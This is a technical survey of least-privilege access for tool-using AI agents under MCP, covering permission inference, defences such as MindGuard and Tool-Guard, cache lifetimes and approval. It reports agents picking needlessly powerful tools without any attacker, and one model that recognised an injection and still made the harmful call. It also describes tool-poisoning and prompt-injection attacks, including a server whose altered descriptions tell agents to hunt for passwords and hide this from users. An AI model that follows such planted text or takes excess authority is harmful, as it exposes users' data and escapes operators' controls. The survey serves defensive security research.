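*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use at each step of a task. Before deployment, it searches the agent's code for tools, runs them in a controlled environment and writes new descriptions based on how they behave. In tests on 500 agent configurations, it found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. A language model then labels each tool as low-risk or high-risk. By default, tools that only read are low-risk and tools that change something are high-risk.

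At each step of a task, the agent proposes some tool calls, and AgenTRIM decides which tools to make available:

| Tools the agent proposes | Tools it gets |
|---|---|
| Only low-risk | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk | Exactly the ones proposed |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools; the high-risk calls wait for a later step |

A second language model, the judge, must also approve each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

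On AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attacked versions of them, AgenTRIM let fewer attacks succeed than the benchmark's own defences did and completed more tasks than an unprotected agent. Runs took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much. Attacks succeeded more often when Betser and colleagues removed either the judge or the progress summary.

For the refund, AgenTRIM would leave both surplus tools, search_customers and read_attachments, available whenever the agent was reading, because they only read data. It would expose create_refund whenever the agent proposed using it, so the judge has to detect a refund for the wrong order. Betser and colleagues report that agents used 100% of the high-risk tools exposed to them, but this follows from a rule that exposes only what the agent has just asked for. The judge's summary draws partly on tool outputs, which may contain text from an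 attacker.

### What goes wrong when a model infers the permissions

AgenTRIM's judge and Noyan's classifier address the weakness of fixed attributes by using a model to interpret the task. The model's errors then affect access decisions, and the evidence suggests that they result in too much access in some cases and too little in others.

Noyan compared two models at the same confidence thresholds. RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained for this purpose, granted an unnecessary permission in 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, with six examples in its prompt, granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 11%. Stricter thresholds reduced unnecessary grants but tended to make the models withhold necessary permissions more often. Noyan had decided in advance that a deployable system must withhold necessary permissions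 in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

The AuthBench benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* tests whether models can identify which files an agent should be able to read, write or run for each of 120 command-line tasks. According to the summary in *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), leading models left out permissions that the work needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model more cautious overall would reduce the excess permissions but leave out more of the needed ones.

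Models are also unreliable when they have the information they need. *SudoBench* (2026) uses pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without any context distinguishing them, ten models on average carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. In one group of tests, labels showing the source of the text raised the share of pairs in which models handled both requests correctly from 6.2% to 49.6%. With these labels, the models handled 91.2% of unauthorised requests correctly but carried out only 58.0% of authorised ones. Adding the rest of the authorisation information lowered the share of authorised requests carried out to 53.8%, partly because models misread the list of permitted actions.

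PAuth aims for more precision by deriving the individual permitted operations from the user's words. Its evaluation in *Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviate from them. The researchers had to rewrite AgentDojo's task descriptions because some were too vague to show which operations the user had authorised. When a description is that vague, the correct behaviour is to ask the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a manipulated prompt could request more than the user intended. Noyan's classifier has the same weakness and, according to Noyan, will grant too much if somebody has tampered with the task description.

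### Powerful tools among the permitted ones

Even a well-chosen set of permissions may allow several tools that can do the same job. ToolPrivBench, the benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), tests which one an agent picks. Each of its 544 scenarios offers three standard tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six is sufficient. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

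Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed least privilege only when an adversary prompts them to. That assumption looks too generous to the agents, because these scenarios contain no adversary.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried giving the agent the attributes as information. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description, and separately tested an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after errors. These are some results with neither and with both:

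| Model | Used a powerful tool before trying every standard one: neither | Both | Finished without a powerful tool: neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

On most models, labels alone mainly led the agent to try all three standard tools once before using a powerful one anyway. Claude rarely did this, but it often reported the errors and stopped, so without guidance it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels take little effort to add to enforcement but can't replace it. Their labels separated standard and powerful tools perfectly, which real labels might not do.

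Training can also help. Tu and Tu trained a model with 4 billion parameters to complete tasks without excess authority. In the best of three training runs, its rate of safe success on their own synthetic tasks rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. On a smaller set of tasks, that run reached 97.6% and the other two reached about 86%. Tu and Tu still recommend permission checks and isolation from other systems.

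### How often can an agent ask?

A person can supply the judgement that fixed attributes lack, but each prompt takes attention. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope needed confirmation for 18–60% of them, depending on how cautious the user was. A simulated user told to be security-conscious had to answer four times as many prompts when each method needed its own permission. The simulation counted prompts but involved no real people, so it doesn't show whether users would read them.

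Data from a real product are less encouraging. Tu and Tu cite Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, but users who approve that often could easily approve a bad one out of habit. Anthropic responded with an automatic mode in which models make many of the approval decisions. Replacing the user with a model brings back the errors of inference, however. In Anthropic's own test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

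Refusing more requests also has drawbacks. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security policies and found that the effects on performance and cost varied by model. An operator therefore can't assume that a policy that works for one agent will work for its replacement.

One arrangement limits the damage from a mistaken inference by letting the model only remove permissions:

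granted = role permissions ∩ inferred permissions

Noyan's design combines role limits with a classifier, so an attacker who manipulates the classifier still can't give the agent permissions beyond its role. If the classifier withholds a permission the task needs, the agent can ask a person for that one permission. In Noyan's test, this would have meant interrupting somebody in about 23 of every 100 tasks, and the person would still have to judge whether the task needed the permission.

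## What changes when the requester is a language model that reads the descriptions?

The filters described so far treat a tool list as a set of options, so the gateway can safely show an agent every tool it is allowed to use. That was true of older matchmakers, which read very little of what a provider wrote. *Semantic web service discovery approaches* (2014) describes a matchmaker by Paolucci and colleagues that compares the classes of a service's inputs and outputs with those in the request. It returns one of four results: an exact match, either of two partial matches in which one class is broader than the other, or failure. Matchmakers based on formal logic usually test for subsumption or contradictions, according to *Semantic Matchmaking as Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (2011).

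A false statement can make a service match requests it shouldn't, but the results for other services stay the same unless the provider can also edit the shared ontology.

A language model reads descriptions differently. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, write an agent's next step as

next action ~ planner(state so far, descriptions of all visible tools)

where "~" means that the model draws its action from a range of possible ones with different probabilities. Every description is an input to every choice, so text about one tool can affect how the model uses another. A description can contain false facts, as before, but it can also praise the tool or give the model instructions.

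Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description or schema. The model normally reads this text before it makes any call, and the text stays in its context at every later step, so the attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs.

### Three effects on the agent's calls

Suppose the shop connects its support agent to an outside server for delivery quotes, and the gateway lists that server's tools for the support role. A customer then asks for the £40 refund on order 1841. A description from the new server could affect the agent's calls in three ways:

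| Effect | Example | Policy on roles and tools | What could detect or prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the described tool to a better one | It uses the new server's order lookup instead of read_order | Allows the call, because both tools are on the list | Vetting the server before the model reads its descriptions |
| The model misuses another, legitimate tool | It emails order details to a stranger | Allows the call, because support agents may send email | Comparing the call with the task |
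| The model makes the right call with altered arguments | It refunds £90 | Allows the call, because support agents may issue refunds | Tracing each argument to its source |

In the second and third cases, the decision point receives a request from a permitted agent to use a permitted tool for a permitted action. A refund limit would catch only amounts above it. This is a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

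The evidence for the first effect is strong. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) got agents to choose a malicious tool in 81–95% of cases, and instructions in the prompt did little to prevent it. In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026), agents chose the malicious tool 83% of the time on average. Automated detectors flagged at most 4.25% of the malicious descriptions, and people found them hardly more suspicious than honest ones.

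*Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) observes that descriptions guide how a model fills in arguments as well as which tool it selects, which makes the third effect possible.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 18 models in July 2026. They ran each model through 11 agent frameworks (the code that connects a model to its tools) and through a bare programming interface. The agents had access to an honest server, a hostile server and a folder containing a fake secret. Across 45 attack scenarios, 22.9% of completed runs ended with the agent making a call that served the attacker.

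The rate depended mostly on the model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor (43.7% against 21.6%), so an operator can't assume that an upgrade will lower the rate. The scenarios came from published attacks, and some models may have seen similar ones in training.

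A model that recognised an attack didn't always resist it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

None of the frameworks checked the content of tool descriptions. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall rates between 23% and 26%. Pydantic AI's rate was lower, at 16.6%, mainly because it doesn't allow two tools to be registered under the same name, and some of the hostile tools reused a legitimate tool's name.

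Shaikh and Montaruli also built the kind of scanner that security guides recommend, which checks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, 6 of them because they mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a different job.

### MindGuard

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of poisoning inside the model as it makes a call. A log of calls can show that the agent sent an email, but not whether the user's request or a tool's description led to it. MindGuard tries to identify which one did by using attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes when the model produces the next one.

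In a normal call, most of the attention goes to the user's request and the description of the chosen tool. In a poisoned call, Wang and colleagues found unusually strong attention to a tool that the model didn't call, and little to the user's request. MindGuard measures this as follows:

1. It divides the model's context into sources: the user's request, each tool's description and the result of each earlier call. It divides the new call into two targets, the choice of tool and the argument values.
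2. It combines the attention scores from all layers of the model, giving the middle layers the most weight. It then removes "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean.
3. For each source s and target t, it adds up the squares of the attention scores between their tokens, giving a weight w(s, t). Squaring prevents thousands of tiny scores from adding up to an apparent influence.
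4. For each tool that the model did not call, it computes a ratio and flags the call if the ratio exceeds a threshold:

ratio(s, t) = w(s, t) / (w(user's request, t) + w(called tool, t))

The weights form what Wang and colleagues call a decision dependence graph, with arrows from the sources to the two parts of the call. Suppose the agent is about to send an email, and the weights for the recipient's address are 0.5 from the delivery-quote tool, 0.2 from the user's request and 0.3 from send_email's own description. The ratio of the delivery-quote tool's weight to the other two combined is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. If the threshold is 0.9, MindGuard flags the call and names the delivery-quote tool as the source.

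MindGuard scores the choice of tool and the arguments separately because copying an address into an argument produces much stronger attention than choosing a tool, so a combined score could hide a suspicious choice. Separate scores also help distinguish misuse of another tool, which shows up in the choice, from altered arguments.

Wang and colleagues tested MindGuard on open models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families. They measured average precision, which summarises how well a detector ranks real attacks above harmless calls across all thresholds. Average precision was 94–99% when the harmless calls came from contexts with no poisoned descriptions, and 82–98% in a harder test where a poisoned description was present but hadn't affected the harmless calls. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool in 95–100% of cases. It added less than a second per call and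 needed no extra model calls.

In practice, an operator has to choose a threshold. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms, poisoned description present | False alarms, no poisoned description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

The test included only 68 successful attacks on this model, and the strictest setting missed six of them. False alarms in a poisoned context may also be useful, since they can alert the operator to a tool that should be removed.

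Most companies can't use MindGuard themselves, because it needs the model's attention scores, which commercial services don't normally provide. Wang and colleagues intend it mainly for model providers and for organisations that run open models. The largest model they tested has about 14 billion parameters, so MindGuard's accuracy on the much larger models behind leading agents is unknown.

The MindGuard paper also proves that every call below the threshold satisfies a security property, but it defines that property using the same attention measure. The proof therefore shows that measured attention was low, which doesn't guarantee that the description had no influence. The paper argues that an attacker would find it hard to change a model's decision without attracting attention, and acknowledges that this argument is heuristic. It doesn't test an attack designed to evade MindGuard.

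MindGuard doesn't address the first effect, because it excludes direct calls to the malicious tool on the grounds that ordinary permission systems can handle them. That is reasonable if the tool asks for unusual permissions. But if an attractive description leads the agent to send order numbers to a stranger's lookup tool, the call depends on the user's request and that tool's description, just as a normal call does.

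### Vetting servers before the model reads them

The simplest defence is to keep unvetted servers away from the model. It is the only one of these defences that can stop all three effects, because a rejected server's text never reaches the model. An operator can use a list of approved servers, or a signed file like the one in Metere's design, and refuse to request a tool list from any other server. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes scanners that inspect tool descriptions and allowlists before an agent runs.

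It also leaves vetting to the operator. Shaikh and Montaruli sent four organisations five reports of weaknesses in tool handling, and the organisations rejected them all. The MCP developers answered that host applications should review tool calls. LangChain's maintainers considered their library the wrong place for validation. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its agent framework, AutoGen, describes MCP servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind Haystack, expected users to vet servers as they would any other outside service.

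If somebody has to approve each new server first, an agent can't discover a useful one in the middle of a task. This hardly matters for an organization with 12 tools, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent that searches a public registry.

Approval also doesn't make an approved server's descriptions safe to read, since a signed file like Metere's doesn't cover them.

### Replacing the provider's text

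An operator can go further and replace the provider's tool descriptions with its own. If it also replaces the descriptions of individual arguments, the provider's text never enters the model's context. Writing these descriptions is practical for a few tools, but probably not for thousands.

TrustDesc, which Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, developed, generates descriptions from each tool's source code:

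1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and follows the code from there. A language model then removes branches that the tool can never reach.
2. A model writes a description from the remaining code. TrustDesc first deletes all comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words, so that the provider can't simply move its message into the code.
3. TrustDesc turns the claims in the description into small tasks and has an agent carry them out. It removes any claim that turns out to be wrong.

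The last step catches errors by the model that wrote the description. In one case, the model wrote that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing "=" to a formula. The test produced an error instead, and TrustDesc corrected the description.

Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% on average with the generated ones. Half of the tasks came from the generated descriptions, which may have slightly raised the score for those descriptions. Replacing the provider's text therefore doesn't seem to make tools much less useful, at least when the code is available. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description took 26 seconds to generate and cost $0.013.

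The security tests were smaller. TrustDesc removed the harmful or misleading text from all seven publicly known examples. In another test, an attacker repeatedly renamed parts of a tool's code to make agents prefer it to an otherwise identical tool. Agents chose the altered version 44.7% to 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The rate didn't rise steadily over 15 rounds, but an attacker could keep the version from the best round. With only 12 tools, it is hard to tell how much of that version's advantage was luck.

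TrustDesc needs the source code, so it can't describe closed-source tools or the many that run only on remote servers. It also assumes that the code isn't malicious. Even a description that matches the code may not convey what matters for security. When Ye and colleagues removed the security checks from a tool, agents still chose the weakened version 41.6% of the time.

### Choosing tools by structured fields

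A registry could instead keep the providers' information but restrict its form. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested this on ordinary sales language, with no hidden instructions or optimised text. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool listings and had to call one tool. Adding four kinds of praise to a listing raised its share of the choices by about 43 percentage points in both models. Adding a checkable specification raised a tool's share no more than adding a single superlative did.

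Praise did not persuade either model to choose a tool that lacked the necessary region or language. But it did lead them to tools with numeric limits that were too low, such as one that accepts 5 MB files for a task with a 300 MB file. In such cases, nano chose the suitable tool this often:

| Format of the listing | No praise | Praise for the unsuitable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 84% | 49% |
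| Structured fields | 88% | 75% |

Fields therefore helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise. With sales text beside the fields, nano kept only part of the improvement, and mini improved only when Wang removed the praise. A registry that adds fields but keeps the prose may gain little.

Some irrelevant influences also remain after the prose is removed. When two listings were identical, the models chose the first one more often, by about 72 points. Wang suggests that registries randomise the order.

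Structured fields are less expressive than prose. They suit limits, regions and prices, but a provider may have no field for an unusual condition, such as a refund tool working only until the warehouse has packed the order. Fields can also contain false information, and Wang notes that registries would need to verify them.

### Separating the planner from suspect text

The remaining approach lets the model read unvetted descriptions but limits which decisions they can affect. Tool-Guard, the defence in Shi and colleagues' paper, starts with all tools in one list and works as follows:

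1. The model proposes a call.
2. One check asks whether the call fits the user's request and the calls made so far. Another asks whether each argument comes from the request or from an earlier result. A language model performs both checks without seeing any tool descriptions.
3. If both checks pass, the call runs. If either fails, Tool-Guard blocks the call and moves the tool in question to a second list.
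4. The model then plans twice, once with the descriptions from each list, and Tool-Guard checks the resulting proposal in the same way.

If the delivery-quote description leads the agent to email a stranger, the checks should block the call, and send_email moves to the second list. When the agent later needs to email the customer, it can plan that step without seeing the delivery-quote description. Hiding send_email instead would have made the task impossible.

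With Tool-Guard, attacks on three models in AgentDojo succeeded between 0.4% and 1.5% of the time on average. Other defences did much worse, including a filter that removes tools irrelevant to the task and two systems, Progent and Drift, that use a model to write security rules for the agent. Shi and colleagues aimed some of the poisoned text at those rule-writing models. A model that infers an agent's permissions needs the same protection from descriptions as the agent.

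Most of Tool-Guard's security comes from its checks, which block bad calls. Planning over separate lists helps the agent finish its work. When Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the second list, attacks succeeded just as rarely, at 2.06%, but the agent completed only 55.7% of ordinary tasks instead of 72.2%. Under attack, it completed 26.8% instead of 58.8%.

Tool-Guard used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and took 3.7 times as long. Poisoned descriptions could still disrupt work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, completed 62% of its tasks without an attack and 38% under attack.

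Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard against attacks designed with knowledge of how it works, and at most 2.06% succeeded. But the test used GPT-4o-mini, which was fairly resistant even without Tool-Guard: the attacks worked on only 6–15% of the 97 tasks. A more susceptible model would have made the test harder for Tool-Guard.

Like MindGuard, Tool-Guard probably can't prevent the model from choosing a tool just because its description is attractive. If the model calls a stranger's order-lookup tool with the correct order number, the call fits the task and its argument comes from the user.

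Separation fails if the supposedly trusted component also reads the descriptions. CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, has one model write the plan without access to outside data and records where each value in the plan comes from. A rule can then require that an email's recipient come from the user. Wang and colleagues point out that the planner still needs the tool descriptions. If a poisoned description leads it to write a stranger's address into the plan, CaMeL records that address as coming from the user, and the rule allows the email. CaMeL therefore needs either vetted descriptions or a system such as MindGuard to trace where the address came from.

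### Would a formal ontology help?

An ontology would help most if a conventional program did the matching and the model never saw the providers' prose. The model would translate the customer's message into a formal request, perhaps for a RefundService that takes an order number. The program would compare this request with the services' formal descriptions and return the best candidate, so praise or instructions in the prose would not affect the choice.

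The benefit disappears if the application then gives the model the selected tool's original definition so that it can fill in the arguments. The model would read fewer descriptions, but a poisoned one could still reach it after matching. To avoid this, the application would have to build the definition from the ontology's class names and explanations, or from text written by the operator. Argument names and descriptions would need the same treatment, since the provider writes those too.

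If descriptions contained no prose, a provider could no longer use its own to make the agent misuse another tool or change the arguments it passes to one, but it could still attract calls by lying. A hostile server can declare itself a RefundService with exactly the right inputs and outputs, and a matchmaker that finds an exact match will rank it first. Attracting calls this way is even easier in the formal system, because the provider only has to copy an honest service's formal description rather than write persuasive prose.

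Requiring an ontology would also remove much of what makes language models useful for finding tools. *A Three Phase Semantic Web Matchmaker* (2021) notes that matching becomes difficult when no service fits a request exactly. A language model can often match a refund request to a tool called "reverse payment". Providers would also have to describe their services in the shared vocabulary, and many don't even fill in MCP's four hints.

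The shop could get most of the same protection without an ontology by writing 12 descriptions by hand. The case for an ontology is stronger in a registry with thousands of tools, where nobody can rewrite every description, but such a registry would also have far more formal claims to verify.

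## What can change between the tool list and the call?

An operator vets a server, checks its descriptions and filters its tools by role before the agent calls a tool, so the information behind those checks can be out of date by the time of the call. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. For example, the shop's agent reads that nobody has refunded order 1841, a colleague refunds it by phone, and the agent refunds it again.

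There is little research on this problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists only two papers on it. The earlier one is *Mind the Gap* (2025), and the later one found the problem in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. A tool list can go out of date in the same way, and so can the approval behind it:

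| What changes | Example | Does a fresh tool list reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's rights | The shop withdraws the support role's right to issue refunds | Yes, if the server filters the list by rights |
| The circumstances | The shop suspends refunds during a fraud incident | Only if the filter also tests for incidents |
| The tool's description | The delivery-quote server adds an instruction to its description | Yes, if something compares it with the old one |
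| The code behind the same description | create_refund starts sending customers' details to an advertiser | No |

### Tool lists without sessions

Until July 2026, an MCP server could change its tool list during a session with a client. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a database server whose query tools would appear on the list once the agent had called a tool named connect_database.

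Nobody had defined how long a session lasts. According to Alexander, ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open from launch until the user quit. So a permission tied to a session would have lasted one call in ChatGPT and perhaps all day in a desktop application.

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions. A server's tool list must no longer depend on the connection or change as a side effect of other requests. It may still change over time, for instance when the provider deploys a new version. It may also differ between callers according to the authorisation in each request, so a server can show finance staff more tools than support staff.

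This limits where the shop can filter tools for a single task. A server can't remember that a connection belongs to a refund and hide everything else. The shop has two options:

- It can issue a token for the task that covers only read_order, create_refund and send_email, and the server can filter the list by that token. This works only if the server recognises permissions that narrow.
- Its own application can remove the other tools after the list arrives and before the model reads it. This works with any server, but the server will still accept calls to the removed tools, so the application has to block those as well.

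AgenTRIM changes the available tools at every step, so it would need to filter them in the application unless the shop issued a new token for each step.

An agent can start subagents to handle parts of a task. Alexander wanted subagents to reuse their parent's stored tool lists, because an application with many subagents otherwise has to request every server's list for each one. But a subagent that needs only read_order would then see all of its parent's tools, and if it also uses its parent's token, it can call them too.

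The database server in Alexander's example now has to list its query tools from the start. Each tool takes a connection_id, which connect_database returns, and a query without a valid one fails. The server therefore checks for a connection when a tool is called, rather than when it lists the tools, as it did before. Alexander advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the identifier, since such identifiers can end up in chat logs.

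### A right revoked after one minute

Each tool list now has a lifetime, ttlMs, in milliseconds. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching*, a client should treat a list as fresh while

now < time received + ttlMs

The lifetime is a hint, and the server may change its tools before it runs out. Suppose the client receives a list with the specification's example value of 300,000 ms, or five minutes, and the shop revokes the agent's right to issue refunds one minute later:

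| Minutes since the list arrived | Does the client show create_refund? | Does a call succeed if the server checks current rights? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 to 5 | Yes | No |
| After 5, once the client has fetched a new list | No | No |

The client still shows the tool for four minutes after the revocation (300,000 − 60,000 = 240,000 ms). During that time, only a check made when the tool is called, such as the second check in Uppala's proxy, can refuse a refund.

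The delay can be much longer. An example in the official PHP developer kit for the Model Context Protocol gives tool lists a lifetime of one hour, which would leave the revoked tool visible for 59 minutes. The Python kit stores lists for at most 24 hours, whatever the server requests. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal that introduced these lifetimes, acknowledges that a malicious server could set an excessive one but calls the risk minimal because clients can ignore it. Even after the stored list expires, the tool's definition may remain in the model's context until the application removes it.

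A server can shorten the delay by sending a notice that its list has changed, which makes the stored copy stale at once. Only clients that have subscribed receive the notice, and the specification recommends but does not require sending it. The server would also have to detect that revoking a right has changed this particular caller's list.

The delay also applies to new permissions. If the shop grants the agent a permission after one minute, the agent may not see the new tool for another four minutes.

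A check at the call helps only if it uses current information. Suppose a token lists the agent's rights and is valid for 30 minutes, and the server reads the rights from the token alone. If, one minute after issuing the token, the shop revokes the agent's right to make refunds, the server will still accept refunds for another 29 minutes. With a two-minute token, it would accept them for one more minute.

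Short-lived tokens limit the delay, but the agent has to renew them often and can't work if the service that issues them is down. Looking up current rights on every call removes most of the delay but adds a request to each call. Neither method helps with a server that turns out to be untrustworthy. For that case, Metere lists freshness checks and revocation for the signed files in attested admission as future work.

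### A filtered list marked as public

The other new field, cacheScope, specifies who may reuse a stored list. If the value is "private", clients may reuse the list only with the same authorisation. If it is "public", a shared gateway may serve one user's copy to anyone.

Suppose a server filters its tool list by role but wrongly marks the result "public". A finance employee's agent requests the list, and the shop's gateway stores it. When the support agent requests its tools, the gateway returns the finance list, including run_payroll. If the server authorises every call, the support agent's call to run_payroll fails, and the mistake discloses only the tool definitions. If the filtered list was the server's only protection, the support agent can run payroll.

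The mistake can also happen in reverse. If the support agent asks first, the finance agent gets the support list and can't find run_payroll until the stored copy expires.

The specification requires servers to apply access controls to each tool, and states that they "MUST NOT rely on `cacheScope` alone to prevent unauthorized access to primitives", where "primitives" means tools, prompts and data resources. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the documentation for the Python kit, also describes the field as a label that does not itself restrict access.

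By default, servers built with the kit mark every list as private and immediately stale, and clients that share a store keep even public lists separate for each user. But a client's store doesn't update when the user changes, so the application has to create a new client when someone logs in as a different user. Otherwise, it may show the previous user's tools.

### Circumstances at the moment of the call

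Rights can stay the same while the circumstances change. The shop's policy might allow refunds only until 18:00, suspend them during a fraud incident, or forbid them for customers whose accounts are frozen. A list that the client fetched at 17:58 can still show create_refund at 18:01. The decision point can refuse the call if it checks the time, the incident flag and the account status at that moment. The list couldn't have reflected the account status, because nobody knew which customer the agent would serve when the client fetched it.

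Even a check at the call leaves a short gap before the tool acts. Two agents might ask to refund order 1841 at almost the same time. The decision point finds no earlier refund in either case and permits both calls. To prevent a double refund, the payment service has to check for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

In one countermeasure from *Mind the Gap*, a language model rewrites the user's request before the agent starts, so that it instructs the agent to act in one step where possible or to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This may prevent some mistakes, but it depends on the agent following the instruction, and another agent could still act between the confirmation and the refund.

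### Tools that changed after approval

A tool can also change after someone has approved it. *ETDI* (2025) calls a malicious change by the provider a "rug pull". It traces the problem to clients that don't recheck a tool's full definition before each call, and to servers whose code can change without the client being notified.

The best-documented case is postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the Postmark service. The security company Koi found that its first 15 versions worked normally. The next, 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark confirmed that the package was an impersonation and that Postmark had not published its own MCP server on npm, the package registry. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package.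 The developer later deleted it from npm, but copies that people had already installed remained.

In August 2026, Pillar Security found a server called productivity-suite that changes its tool descriptions after a client starts using it (Fogel, *Deadbugz*, 2026). The server offers two harmless tools for formatting and summarising text. It counts each client's calls, and after the third it returns new descriptions that contain instructions for the agent to look for passwords and access keys and to hide this from the user. A brief security test would probably stop before the third call. The attacker tried to add the server to other people's projects through 23 proposed changes on GitHub. None had been merged when Fogel reviewed them, so there may have been few victims or none.

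MCP's July revision forbids servers from changing the tool list as a side effect of calls, as the Deadbugz server did, but an attacker has no reason to follow the rule. A client that receives a new description can't easily tell an attack from an ordinary update.

Sometimes an approval doesn't cover later changes to what was approved. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, studied Cursor, a code editor with AI features. When a project contained a configuration for an MCP server, Cursor prompted the user to approve it, but tied the approval only to the server's name. In a demonstration, the researchers got a harmless command approved, then replaced it with one that gave them control of the computer. Cursor ran the new command without prompting the user again. Since an update on 29 July 2025, any change to the configuration, even an added space, requires new approval.

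Microsoft (2026) illustrates a similar pattern with a finance team's agent, without naming an affected company. A tool for checking invoices keeps its name, but a hidden instruction appears in its description. The agent then sends the tool a summary of 30 unpaid invoices, using only permissions it already has. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated that tools registered by websites in the browser can also change while an agent is working.

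### Pinning a tool's definition

An operator can detect a changed description by storing a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval. The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short value that software computes from a text and that changes if even one character of the text changes. Pinning a definition means allowing the tool only while the two match:

usable(t) exactly when hash(current definition of t) = hash(approved definition of t)

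The hash should cover everything that the model or the policy reads, including argument descriptions and annotations. The application needs to put the fields in a fixed order before hashing them, or a harmless reordering will look like a change.

Fogel recommends comparing fingerprints in this way and requiring new approval before a changed tool can influence sensitive actions. The comparison would catch the new descriptions in Deadbugz if the client repeated it whenever it fetched the list. However, the server also delivered malicious instructions through MCP's separate prompts feature, and comparing only the tools' fingerprints would have missed those.

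*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and found no tool definitions in any of their 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no field for them. An operator must therefore take the first fingerprint of the approved definition from the running server. If the description is already poisoned at that point, pinning only keeps it from changing.

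*MCP-38* points out that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since approval. It recommends that clients store hashes and keep a permanent log of changes. The July revision doesn't appear to add such a check, based on the changes listed in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*.

If providers signed each version of a definition together with its version number, a client could also refuse to go back to an older one. But in a rug pull the provider makes the change, so the new version would have a valid signature. Someone would still need to approve each version.

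Microsoft advises companies to review a new tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's instructions. How well this works depends on how often definitions change and whether anyone reads the changes. Cursor's rule is simple and hard to evade, but it requires approval even when only the spacing has changed. Users tend to accept permission prompts, so many might also approve a poisoned update. Showing reviewers only the changed words would make the review easier.

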